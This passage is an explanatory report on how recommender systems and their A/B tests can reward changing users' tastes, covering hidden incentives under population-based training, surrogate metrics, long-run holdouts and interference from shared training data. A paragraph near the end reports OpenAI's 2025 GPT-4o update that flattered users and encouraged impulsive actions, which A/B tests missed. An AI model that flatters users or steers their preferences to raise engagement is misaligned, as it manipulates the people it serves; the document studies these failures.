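The baselines, dates and definitions of retention differ, so the table cannot show which system is best. It does show that a system with an immediate reward can bring people back about as effectively as one that plans for their return. *ConAlign* (2026) gives another example from Kuaishou, where correcting for biased data when training a ranking model raised the number of daily users by 0.069%. The researchers attribute the increase to recovering interests that the old model had suppressed.

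### What outsiders cannot know

A paper usually describes one component at one date, so YouTube's publications from 2018 and 2019 do not establish what it runs in 2026. Chen and colleagues explain that whenever YouTube adopts a change, the improved system supplies the data and serves as the baseline for the next test. Their reported gains therefore cannot simply be added together, and none of them measures the difference between the final system and the one before RL.

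Even a successful launch may cover only part of a platform. In June 2025, OneRec handled about 25% of requests in Kuaishou's short-video feeds. *SWIM* (August 2026) still describes a conventional pipeline on the main feed, with separate stages for retrieval, ranking and re-ranking. In the last stage, one model generates about 70 lists of videos and another selects the best. Replacing the second model raised time in the app by 0.351%. The paper does not report how much traffic each design serves, or whether the retention system from 2023 still sets any weights.

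Outsiders also lack many of the numbers needed to work out a system's incentives. Neither paper gives YouTube's discount factors, and X has released only part of its code. Changing a weight or a time limit can alter which items a system favours, even if the published design stays the same.

Companies also choose which results to publish. *ConAlign* notes that most changes to mature recommenders' algorithms have negligible or even negative effects on long-term engagement, so the published gains probably come from the unusually successful ones. A platform that publishes nothing may still run RL across sessions.

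## Can A/B testing make a short-sighted system favour changing its users?

A recommender trained only on the reward from the current video must still do well in an A/B test before a company adopts it, and the test may measure what users do over days or weeks. A/B testing can therefore favour recommenders for effects on users that were not part of the training reward.

### The two items as a test

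Suppose a platform shows one group of newcomers only the explainer and another group only the serial. Neither version learns or plans. After one impression, the explainer has 0.5 expected clicks and the serial has 0.3. After two, the serial is ahead with 1.1 to the explainer's 1.0, and after ten it is ahead with 7.5 to 5.0. An engineer who reads the results after the first impression therefore keeps the explainer, which leaves users as they were, but one who reads them any later keeps the serial, which turns every user into a follower.

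If a newcomer has to see the serial m times before becoming a follower, the serial's total over n impressions is 0.3m + 0.8(n − m). This exceeds the explainer's 0.5n when

n > 5m/3

With one impression a day, a fourteen-day test would favour the serial if conversion took eight days, but not if it took nine. The length of the test affects how much later rewards count, much as the discount factor does in RL.

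The competing versions can also be ordinary click predictors. Of the two described earlier, the one that ignores viewing history gets 7.5 clicks and the one that uses it gets 5.0, so the platform would keep the first. That predictor's forecast for newcomers is badly wrong, but the error leads it to convert them, which brings in the extra clicks. The A/B test therefore rewards changing users, even though training rewarded neither predictor for doing so.

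### Hidden and revealed incentives

Besides the present and hidden incentives described earlier, Krueger and colleagues define revealed and pursued incentives. An incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the rewarded behaviour more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. It may not pursue a revealed incentive, for example because it has too little data or because another improvement increases its reward more.

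Their main claim is that changing the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive, even if the performance measure stays the same. They tested this by adding an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After a set number of training steps, called the interval, the loop ranks the learners by performance. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Because the loop copies learned parameters as well as settings, it can spread a behaviour that ordinary training discourages.

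### Two unit tests

The researchers needed problems so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. One is the two-number prediction problem described earlier, in which distorting the prediction for one number removes the variation from the other at the next step. The distortion adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error, so it lowers the total error in the long run if the variance it removes is larger than that.

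The other problem is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, and its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now than cooperating, but lowers the next reward by 1. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating is better if the discount factor is above 0.5, but the researchers set it to 0, so a myopic learner should defect.

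The name "cooperate" is confusing because it refers to the unwanted behaviour in this test. A learner that cooperates gives up some reward now to move its environment into a more rewarding state, as a platform does when it shows a newcomer the serial.

The game gave much the same result as the prediction problem. Learners trained only with REINFORCE, the algorithm behind YouTube's 2018 system, almost never took up the unwanted behaviour, but many did under population-based training. In both tests, the behaviour was more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain a lucky outlier, and with shorter intervals, which give the loop more chances to copy that outlier.

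### Why a short-run measure does not prevent this

One explanation is that the outer loop optimises reward over a longer period than the learners do. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximises the sum of rewards over the interval. Learners then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step.

Under population-based training, however, the learners cooperated even when the loop ranked them after every step on a single reward. Krueger and colleagues argue that this happens because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so it tends to be in a good state when the loop evaluates it.

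Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five cooperating learners, one of which switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, the highest reward, so the loop copies it over one of the others. At the next step the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because of its earlier defection. One step later both defectors earn −0.5 while the cooperators earn 0, and the loop starts to replace the defectors.

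An A/B test that counted only the latest day's clicks could work the same way. After users have had nine impressions in their groups, the tenth yields 0.8 expected clicks from the serial and 0.5 from the explainer. Although the test measures only one impression, each version has already affected its users by then.

A similar correlation can mislead a single learner with no outer loop. With a discount factor of zero, Q-learning averages the rewards that followed each move. If each move were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, the averages would be −0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so the learner would defect. But the learner explored only 10% of the time and otherwise chose the move with the higher average. Most of its cooperation therefore followed cooperation and earned 0, while most of its defection followed defection and earned −0.5.

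In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. In the full set, this happened in ten of thirty runs, and the behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. It depended on a hand-set start, in which the learner had one artificial memory of a defection that went badly and the game began as if it had just cooperated. Without such a start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a learner with a zero discount factor would fail to be myopic in practice.

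### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. One user arrives at each step, and types that are more loyal to the site arrive more often. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict which article the user will click, and its prediction determines which type of article appears at the top. The loyalty of the user's type then changes in proportion to that type's interest in the top article, and its interest in that type of article rises relative to the others.

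The researchers built both effects into the simulation, so users change with or without an outer loop. They tested whether selection makes users change more. In each of 20 trials, they compared 20 learners trained separately with 20 learners under an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. This loop made no random changes to the settings, so any difference came from copying alone.

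With the outer loop, the learners became accurate sooner. The user base and users' interests both changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. These results held for different rates of change, as long as the user base started out roughly evenly split between types and was set to change faster than interests.

When the researchers compared learners with the same accuracy, the outer loop was associated with larger shifts only above about 60% accuracy, and with smaller shifts below that. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. But accuracy is partly a result of the shift, because users with concentrated interests are easier to predict. The 60% figure therefore should not be read as a general threshold of ability.

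This outer loop selects for accurate predictions, so the simulation is closer to Russell's claim about predictable users than a test that selected for clicks would be. The simulation also has no penalty for driving users away, because exactly one user arrives at every step, however many types have lost interest, and accuracy is measured only on those who arrive.

A company can avoid that flaw by counting everyone assigned to each version in its test. In the earlier example, where a feed full of serials drives away half of the less interested users, the average click rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 among those who remain but falls to 0.45 among everyone assigned. Counting everyone, or measuring retention, penalises a version for losing users but not for changing the ones who stay.

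### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again with context swapping. It places N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive, which the outer loop then ranks higher instead.

In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was the prisoner's dilemma with small populations and short intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In every run, swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

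In the news simulation, it did not work. Without an outer loop it slowed learning, and with one it made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed. The researchers say this is because the copies start with the same users but become different over time, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another.

This failure matters because real users also differ and become less alike over time, and a platform might well try something similar. It could randomly reassign users to versions on every visit, so that no version keeps the users it has changed.

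The two-item example suggests another reason this can fail. Suppose the platform reassigns each user by coin toss before every impression, so both versions always get the same mix of newcomers and followers. By the second impression, half of the users are followers and the serial's click rate is 0.55, already above the explainer's 0.5. Over ten impressions, the serial averages 0.70 clicks per impression and the explainer 0.50, so the serial still wins.

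In the prisoner's dilemma, earlier cooperation adds 1 to the next reward whichever move the learner makes, so swapping spreads the benefit evenly. But a user who follows the serial is worth more only to a version that shows it. Reassigning users means a version no longer keeps all the users it changed, but those users are still worth less to a rival that doesn't show the serial.

### Does a company's testing programme resemble this outer loop?

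Krueger and colleagues experimented only on simulated learners, so applying their results to a company is an inference. Its strength depends on how closely the company's A/B testing resembles population-based training.

A/B testing follows a clearly similar cycle, in which a company builds several versions, measures how users respond, keeps the best and builds on it. Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that platforms' leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a substantial amount of engagement for it. He cites YouTube's decision in 2012 to maximise watch time instead of clicks. Clicks fell at first, but long-run retention rose. Anyone who judged the change by its early effect on clicks would have rejected it, just as they would have rejected the serial after one impression.

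Viewers may have stayed because YouTube showed them fewer videos with misleading titles, not because their tastes changed. Cunningham reports that platforms have often raised retention by demoting low-quality content, but that reducing content such as hate speech or hyper-partisan politics often lowers it. Selecting for retention can therefore favour both changes that users would welcome and changes that they or others would regret.

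Some companies have automated parts of the cycle. *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (2019) describes a search algorithm that uses live test results to choose which settings to try next, and gives the ranking of Facebook's News Feed as an example.

The closest published match to an outer loop comes from YouTube, where Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, use language models to do much of the work of engineers. They write the task as a problem with two levels:

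Φ* = the Φ that maximises M(θ*(Φ))

Φ is the design of the ranking system, including its architecture and the definition of its reward. θ*(Φ) is the parameters that training produces under that design, and M is the company's most important metrics, measured in live tests. One agent proposes designs and scores them on logged data. A second agent ranks the candidates each day, starts live tests of the most promising and ends tests that look unpromising. Both agents have the results of past tests when they make their next choices.

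The system runs about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten when engineers run them by hand. In one case the agents tuned four settings of the reward using only live test results. Within two weeks they found a combination that raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and a metric for one part of the site by 0.21%. Engineers had tried for several months without finding settings that improved both. The ranking model already used RL to estimate value from behaviour within a session, so it was not fully short-sighted, but the live tests could reward effects that took longer to appear.

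Kuaishou's system, described in *AgentX* (2026), uses live A/B test results as its "authoritative reward signal". In three weeks it turned 374 ideas into ten changes ready for launch, which raised time in the app by 0.561%. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that adjusts how many candidate videos each source may contribute. The agent revises the settings every three days and keeps a record of the last three rounds. The final settings raised viewing sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15%. All three papers report engagement or business metrics, but none tests whether the winning versions changed users' tastes.

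### Where the resemblance weakens

People still make many of the choices, because a test can only select from versions that someone has proposed. As Cunningham notes in *Experiment Interpretation and Extrapolation* (2023), there are trillions of possible policies, so companies can't test them all. They rely mostly on intuition informed by observational data, and use experiments to confirm it.

People can also overrule the main metric. According to Cunningham, platforms accept some loss of retention to limit content they consider harmful. Kuaishou blocks changes that severely damage other important metrics. When the damage is moderate, it sends the change to human reviewers, who may approve it if the gain is large enough. At YouTube, engineers supply the initial research idea and review the test results.

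This kind of review can stop a version whose effect on users is visible and unwelcome. It is less useful when nobody knows why a version won. An engineer comparing the two click predictors in the example would see only that the one without viewing history got 50% more clicks.

Each live test also yields little information. A single test can require millions of samples, according to the 2019 work on Bayesian optimisation, because the signal is weak compared with the noise. If engagement varied between users with a standard deviation equal to its mean, a test would need about 63 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05% change. Platforms can reduce this number by adjusting for users' earlier behaviour. A verdict of "keep" or "discard" conveys at most one bit. Platforms can therefore use tests to choose between a limited number of designs, but not to adjust millions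 of parameters individually, as training does.

A test may end before slow effects appear. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) argues that changes in who stays on a service can take a long time to settle, partly because of monthly billing at companies such as Netflix. Azhar and colleagues' agent has a memory of only nine days, so it would have trouble linking a change in users to a setting it chose a month earlier.

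Retraining makes A/B testing even less like population-based training, which copies a successful learner's parameters. A company often keeps the winning design but trains its model again on new logs. A history-aware predictor that happened to overstate newcomers' interest in the serial could win a test of ten impressions by converting them to it. But the next round of training would correct the forecast, and the platform would go back to showing newcomers the explainer.

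Retraining does not remove an effect that comes from the design. If the winning predictor lacks viewing history, its estimate for the serial settles at 0.75 after retraining, and the platform keeps converting every newcomer. Weights in a ranking formula also persist. In the earlier example with shares, any weight above 5 puts the serial first for newcomers, so a ten-impression test between weights of 4 and 6 would favour 6, and later training would not change that weight. A reward definition is also part of the design, so YouTube's use of live tests to tune one is closer to the simulations than an ordinary test between two trained models is.

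## What do A/B tests miss when users change slowly?

A platform that cares about the next two months can pick the wrong version if it relies on a two-week test. If each user gets one impression a day and a newcomer has to see the serial twenty times before becoming a follower, then after two weeks the serial has 4.2 expected clicks per user and the explainer has 7.0. After nine weeks, the serial is ahead by 40.4 to 31.5.

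*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies handle this problem, based on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 tests a year. A typical test lasts between three days and three months, and many last two weeks or less. Yet the companies care most about business results tracked by the quarter or the year. The workshop's standard problem is to predict how a ranking change will affect the number of daily users six months from now, given seven days of clicks, likes and return visits.

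### Why early results drift

The effect of a change can grow or fade as users get used to it. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes two common patterns from tests at Microsoft. In a novelty effect, people try something because it is new and then lose interest. In a primacy effect, they use it more as they adopt it. Both are forms of user learning, a change in behaviour that comes from experience of the new version.

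One of their examples is a test on the MSN homepage, where Microsoft replaced a button that opened Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the button next to it by 27%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. But the extra clicks on the new button fell quickly from day to day. The researchers believe that people clicked it expecting Outlook.com, then tried the neighbouring button to see if it had changed too. Microsoft stopped the test midway to avoid annoying its users. On this account, engagement rose because people were confused and fell as they learned what the button did, though they presumably wanted their email throughout.

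Most participants in the 2026 workshop agreed that novelty effects are common but disagreed about how often such effects change a decision. One platform ignores the first few days of data. Retention takes longer to respond. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, it is 28% of the way there on day 14 and 88% after three months.

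### Predicting two months from two weeks

Companies usually rely on a surrogate, a short-run measure used to predict a long-run outcome, instead of waiting for the outcome. The simplest surrogate is an early reading of the same metric, and Sigerson and colleagues report that more elaborate ones often do no better.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked this approach on 1,098 test groups from 200 tests of personalisation algorithms at Netflix. They predicted each member's average daily outcome over 63 days from the first 14 days:

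predicted average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

Y₁ is the member's outcome on day 1, Y₂ the outcome on day 2, and so on. The researchers fitted the β weights to older data from the same members or to data from a similar test. The estimated long-run effect of a new version is the average prediction for its group minus the average prediction for the control group.

If Netflix had launched every version with a statistically significant gain, it would have made the same decision from the two-week predictions as from the two-month measurements about 95% of the time. Using the predictions, it would never have launched a version that was significantly harmful at two months.

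The 95% figure is high partly because few changes have a detectable effect. Of the versions predicted to win, 79% did win at two months, and these made up 65% of all two-month winners. Combined with the 95% figure, these percentages imply that only about a tenth of the versions won at two months. Never launching anything would therefore have matched the two-month decision about 90% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing more than makes up for the missed winners. Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to get the same total gain, but shortening tests from two months to two weeks could free enough capacity for up to 300% more. This reasoning works well for changes whose effects appear within two months, but it doesn't cover slower ones. The comparison also somewhat favours the surrogate, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average.

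Netflix has since adopted a proxy that combines several metrics, with weights based on past experiments. Its researchers compared possible rules for deciding which changes to launch on 123 earlier tests, most of them similar to the recommendation changes they expected to test next. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that the company had computed the new proxy for 257 tests.

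A surrogate gives the right long-run effect only if the short-run measures capture every way the change affects the later outcome. The slow serial breaks this condition because, for the first two weeks, its future followers click exactly as often as people who will never become followers. A model fitted to users with stable habits would predict 0.3 clicks a day for nine weeks, or 18.9 in total, instead of the actual 40.4, and so would rank the serial below the explainer.

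Acting on a surrogate can also make it less reliable. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds that engagement on day 7 correlates with engagement on day 60. If the company then sends users a notification every seven days, it can raise day-7 engagement without raising day-60 engagement.

### When early and late results disagree

Most participants did not consider it a common problem for a change to help at first but hurt later, or the other way round. They suspected that published work overstates how often these reversals happen because they make better stories. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find any test in which a significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction. More often, the effect keeps its direction but changes in size. In a test at Pinterest, badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by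 2.5% in the long run.

This is reasonable evidence about typical product changes, but the sample is selective. Companies usually end tests early if the effect is very large in either direction, and they reserve long tests for changes they consider important. Sigerson and colleagues list the shortage of systematic public evidence as an open problem. Even if the effect reversed in only one test in a thousand, a platform running 10,000 tests a year would have ten reversals a year.

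Platforms look for slow effects with a long-run holdout, a group of users who do not receive certain changes for months or years. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook runs thousands of tests every day and uses such a group to measure their cumulative impact. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that teams commonly decide whether to launch a feature after a test of one or two weeks, while the company judges the team's results by comparison with a holdout over six to twelve months.

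The clearest reversals involve content quality. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. The terms against clickbait and pages stuffed with ads made the most difference. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active.

YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the holdout's. When Facebook limited notifications to the more relevant ones, time spent on the platform fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. A two-week test judged on activity alone would have favoured the wrong version in all three cases. These results could have occurred without a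 change in taste, because people may have learned whether the feed or the notifications were worth opening.

A short A/B test can also mislead about the size of an effect even when it gets the direction right. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which the music service Pandora varied the number of ads for almost 35 million listeners over 21 months. The listeners were split into nine groups, which heard averages of 2.7 to 5.0 ads an hour. By the final month, the group with the fewest ads was listening 1.8% more than the control group, and the group with the most was listening 2.9% less.

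These differences took 12 to 15 months to settle. A 1% increase in ads lowered listening by about 0.02% at first but by 0.07% at the end, so a test of a month or two could have understated the loss in listening by a factor of three. Most of the loss came from people who used Pandora on fewer days or stopped using it. Goli and colleagues suggest that listeners may need time to notice a small increase in ads, and that listening habits change gradually. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment in which listening also took more than a year to stabilise, although the effect on paid subscriptions settled in less than six months.

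### How Google isolated what users had learned

Running a test for longer does not by itself show whether users have changed. In month six, the difference between two groups combines the immediate effect of what they see that day with the effect of anything they have learned since month one. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how they separated these effects on Google's search page. They studied ad blindness, in which people become less likely to click on ads after seeing poor ones, and the opposite effect, ad sightedness.

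Tracking the difference between the groups did not work, because what users learn often has a much smaller effect than the change to the page itself, and the immediate effect of that change varies with the seasons and with Google's other updates. The researchers tried to correct for this variation with statistical models and found it basically impossible.

Google measured slow changes in users' behavior by adding a second stage to the A/B test. For about three months, one group sees version A of the ads and another sees version B. Google then shows everyone version A. Both groups now face the same system at the same time, so any remaining difference in how often they click must come from their different histories. A similar comparison before the test checks that the groups started out alike.

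This design produces no result until the treatment is over. To follow users as they learn, Google added people who see version B for only one day. It draws them at random each day from a large pool of users who otherwise see version A, and compares them with the users who have seen B from the start:

learned effect on day t = click rate of long-exposed users under B − click rate of newly exposed users under B

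Both click rates come from day t. Sadeghi and colleagues show why the subtraction works. They write the average outcome as a baseline α, plus an effect of the date βₜ, the immediate effect of the treatment τ and the learned effect δₜ:

long-exposed users: α + βₜ + τ + δₜ

newly exposed users: α + βₜ + τ

Everything except δₜ cancels. Even if B's immediate effect is larger in December, it cancels, because both groups see B that month.

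In *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), Hohnhold and colleagues applied the method to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads. Users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had seen, measured by how relevant the ads were and how good their landing pages were. These shifts roughly followed exponential curves, with the same learning rate for all ten changes. Short tests might have supported showing more ads, but Google used the findings to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which it reports was good for both users and the business.

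Sadeghi and colleagues also propose a cheaper estimate that needs only an ordinary A/B test. It measures how much the difference between the groups has changed since the first day:

δₜ = (Tₜ − T₁) − (Cₜ − C₁)

T and C are the average outcomes for the treatment and control groups. The weakness is that anything else that alters the difference over time also counts as learning. This matters for recommenders because the algorithm is learning about users as well. If a new version gradually discovers tastes that people already had, its lead will grow even if nobody changes. (When both groups' data train the same model, the comparison has a further problem.)

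### Looking for a changed preference

Google's design could reveal a preference shift caused by recommendations. Suppose seeing the serial once is enough to make a newcomer a follower. A platform shows some newcomers the serial and others the explainer for ten impressions, then shows everyone the serial. The first group clicks with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3. The difference of 0.5 is the effect of what the groups saw earlier.

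The test can detect a change in what users want only if it offers the kind of item they may have come to want. If the platform showed everyone the explainer at the end, both groups would click with probability 0.5 and the test would miss the change. Measuring can also remove the difference between the groups. Showing the serial once makes everyone a follower, so both groups click equally often at the next impression. Drawing a new group of newcomers each day, as Google did, avoids this.

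The platform has to show both groups the same items in the same positions, at least for a short time. Giving them the same recommender is not enough, because a recommender that uses viewing history will show them different items. In the example, it would offer followers the serial and newcomers the explainer, and their click rates would be 0.8 and 0.5. The difference of 0.3 would mix the effect of people's histories with the effect of the items now in front of them. The platform could show everyone the same items when a long-run holdout ends, since the holdout group and everyone else will already have had months of different recommendations.

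A/B test results can be misleading when users leave. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) simulates a streaming service that adds advertisements between streams, which raises ad clicks at first but also makes people leave. Among active users, the average estimated effect on clicks was +0.32 in the first week and +0.02 in the long run. Including the clicks lost because people had left, the estimated change in total future clicks was −0.70. Departures can also look like a change in taste, as in the earlier example of a feed full of serials. Tests that identify people by cookie have another source of error, because users who delete their cookies can end up in a different group.

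Even a clean difference between the groups shows only that experience changed behaviour, and tastes may not have changed. Showing both groups a trailer before the final comparison would reduce the differences due to ignorance. Google's results have the same limit, because someone who stops clicking on ads may have learned that the ads are poor but still want the same things from a search engine.

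Spotify researchers made this kind of comparison after an experiment with personalised podcast recommendations. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports that listening in the two groups was essentially identical once the experiment ended. The researchers conclude that short exposure to the recommendations did not change what users sought out for themselves. This is evidence against a large, lasting effect from that experiment, but it doesn't rule out an effect from years of recommendations.

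### What more time cannot fix

A longer test gives a better estimate of how much people will click and whether they will stay, but it doesn't show whether a recommender satisfied a taste or created one. In the earlier example, one woman acquired a taste for the serial and the other would always have enjoyed it, yet each is expected to click 7.5 times in ten impressions and 79.5 times in a hundred. A platform that counts clicks gives its recommender the same credit for both, however long the test runs.

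Some preference shifts do not change total activity. If a feed turned keen gardeners into equally keen gamblers who clicked and returned as often, a test that measured only clicks and return visits would find no difference. The quality reversals at Facebook and YouTube became visible because activity eventually changed, but a person whose tastes have changed may have no reason to leave.

Extending a test can even increase the reward for changing users, as with the slow serial. A longer test measures clicks more accurately, but it doesn't measure what users wanted beforehand or whether they are glad of the change.

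What people engage with can also differ from what they say they want, even when their tastes stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Questions about users' lives as a whole are harder to use in tests, because ranking changes typically move measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations within one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change and found no difference in well-being between those who had received it and those held out of it for six months. Platforms could still have an effect, since small effects are hard to detect and a test of individuals misses changes in what publishers produce.

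OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it released an update to ChatGPT that made its GPT-4o model more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the test results were favourable.

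OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Three days later, it added in a fuller account that the A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show the problem. The second explanation probably matters more here, because the problem became clear within days of the release. A longer test of the same ratings might only have confirmed that people liked being agreed with. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. It also started adding direct tests for sycophancy to its release process, and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B results look good.

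## What goes wrong when both arms of a test train the same system?

Even a long test that measures the right things can mislead if its two groups, or arms, influence each other. This often happens with recommenders because they usually keep learning from both arms during the test.

### The assumption behind the comparison

A company runs an A/B test to learn what would happen if it gave everyone the new version instead of the old one. It estimates this by subtracting the control group's average result from the treatment group's. Apart from chance error, this difference is right if the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA) holds. Under SUTVA, one user's result does not depend on which version other users get, and neither version has hidden variants. Statisticians call it interference when one user's treatment affects another's result.

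Interference is common on large platforms. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) notes that Facebook found it in tests of content ranking, where it arose because users influence their contacts and items compete with each other. LinkedIn found that feedback from viewers changed what creators did.

Sharing training data between the arms violates both parts of the assumption. What control users see depends partly on what treatment users did, and the control version itself varies with whose data trained it.

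### How shared data can erase an effect

Users' responses during a test become training data for the next model. Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, points out that if a share p of users is in the treatment arm, these data are a mixture:

training data = p × treatment data + (1 − p) × control data

After a full launch, the model would train only on data from the treatment version, and without a launch, only on data from the control version. Pooling data from both during the test therefore gives each version a model that neither would have alone.

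The two-item example shows how much this can distort a result. Suppose new users arrive every week and get ten impressions each. The platform uses a click predictor that ignores user history, and retrains it on each week's log. The predictor estimates a click probability of 0.425 for the serial and 0.5 for the explainer, so the platform shows everyone the explainer. The platform then tests a boost that puts the serial first for half of the new users.

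1. In the first week, treatment users see only the serial and make 7.5 expected clicks each. Control users see only the explainer and make 5.0. The difference of 2.5 is the true effect of the boost.
2. The platform retrains the predictor on both arms' data, and its estimate for the serial rises to 0.75.
3. In the second week, the control version also ranks the serial first, although nobody has changed its rules. Both arms make 7.5 clicks, and the difference is zero.

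Without the test, the control version would have kept showing the explainer. The boost has turned the new users in both arms into followers, so even a careful comparison of their tastes would find no difference. An engineer who reads the second week's results would wrongly conclude that the boost does nothing.

The arms can also interfere with each other when they differ only in their ranking weights. Si gives the example of a treatment that puts more weight on predicted viewing time and so shows more long videos. The shared models then train on more long videos, which changes their predictions for both arms.

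### Symbiosis bias

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, which appeared at the Web Conference in 2025, call this error symbiosis bias. In their model, the result for user i is

Yᵢ = β(zᵢ) + δ(zᵢ) × M + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × γ(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the version user i gets (1 for treatment, 0 for control), β is the version's direct effect, M is the number of items it can recommend, and δ is the version's gain from each extra item. The weight wᵢⱼ is how much user j's data inform user i's recommendations, and γ is how much i's version benefits from data produced under j's version.

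In the simplest case, both versions benefit equally from the same data, so γ depends only on which version produced them. A test that ignores the sharing then has a bias of

bias = W × (γ₀ − γ₁)

where W is the average total weight of other users' data. The benefit of the data cancels out of the comparison because both arms receive it. The test therefore understates the treatment if the treatment produces the more useful data, as the boost did, and overstates it if the control does.

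Brennan and colleagues also simulated 100 users over 100 periods, with ten new items arriving in each. After ten periods of random recommendations, they compared pairs of algorithms. One algorithm recommended at random, another knew what each user would like best, and two relied on similarities between items or between users. Ordinary tests gave biased results in most cases. In the worst case, the test overstated the rate at which an algorithm's users chose items by nearly a factor of ten. The bias often arose because one algorithm benefited from the other's exploration without having to make those exploratory recommendations to its own users.

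The field evidence comes from a test that assigned whole countries to one of two versions of a large commercial recommender. The treatment boosted recently published content. In control countries, engagement with recent content rose more where people's earlier viewing had overlapped more with that of treated countries. In treated countries, overlap made almost no difference. This pattern suggests that data from treated countries influenced recommendations in control countries. But it is a correlation from a before-and-after comparison, and Brennan and colleagues say it is not rigorous evidence of how well grouping users reduces the bias.

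### What it costs to separate the arms

A data-diverted test trains each version only on its own arm's data. In the two-item example, the control predictor would get no data on the serial's success and would keep showing the explainer. But each version has less data than it would after a launch, and this may hurt one version more than the other, especially if the arms differ in size. A platform can reduce the problem by comparing two arms of equal size and leaving all other users out of the analysis.

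Training each arm only on its own data can also create differences between identical versions. Si simulated tests in which both arms used the same algorithm, so a standard significance test should have wrongly found a difference in 5% of runs. It found a difference in viewing time in 65% of runs when each arm trained on its own data, and in 7% when the arms trained on pooled data. The standard calculation accounts for random variation between users but not for the extra variation from training two models.

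A cluster-randomised test groups similar users, for instance by country, and gives everyone in a cluster the same version. Data still pass between clusters, but this matters little if the clusters have little in common. The test is less precise because it has only as many independent units as clusters. By Brennan and colleagues' rough rule, a test on a million users in 100 equal clusters has about 100 times the statistical error of one that assigns users individually. In their main simulations, clustering reduced bias the least of the three designs they compared, but it did not add a new bias by shrinking the data or the catalogue.

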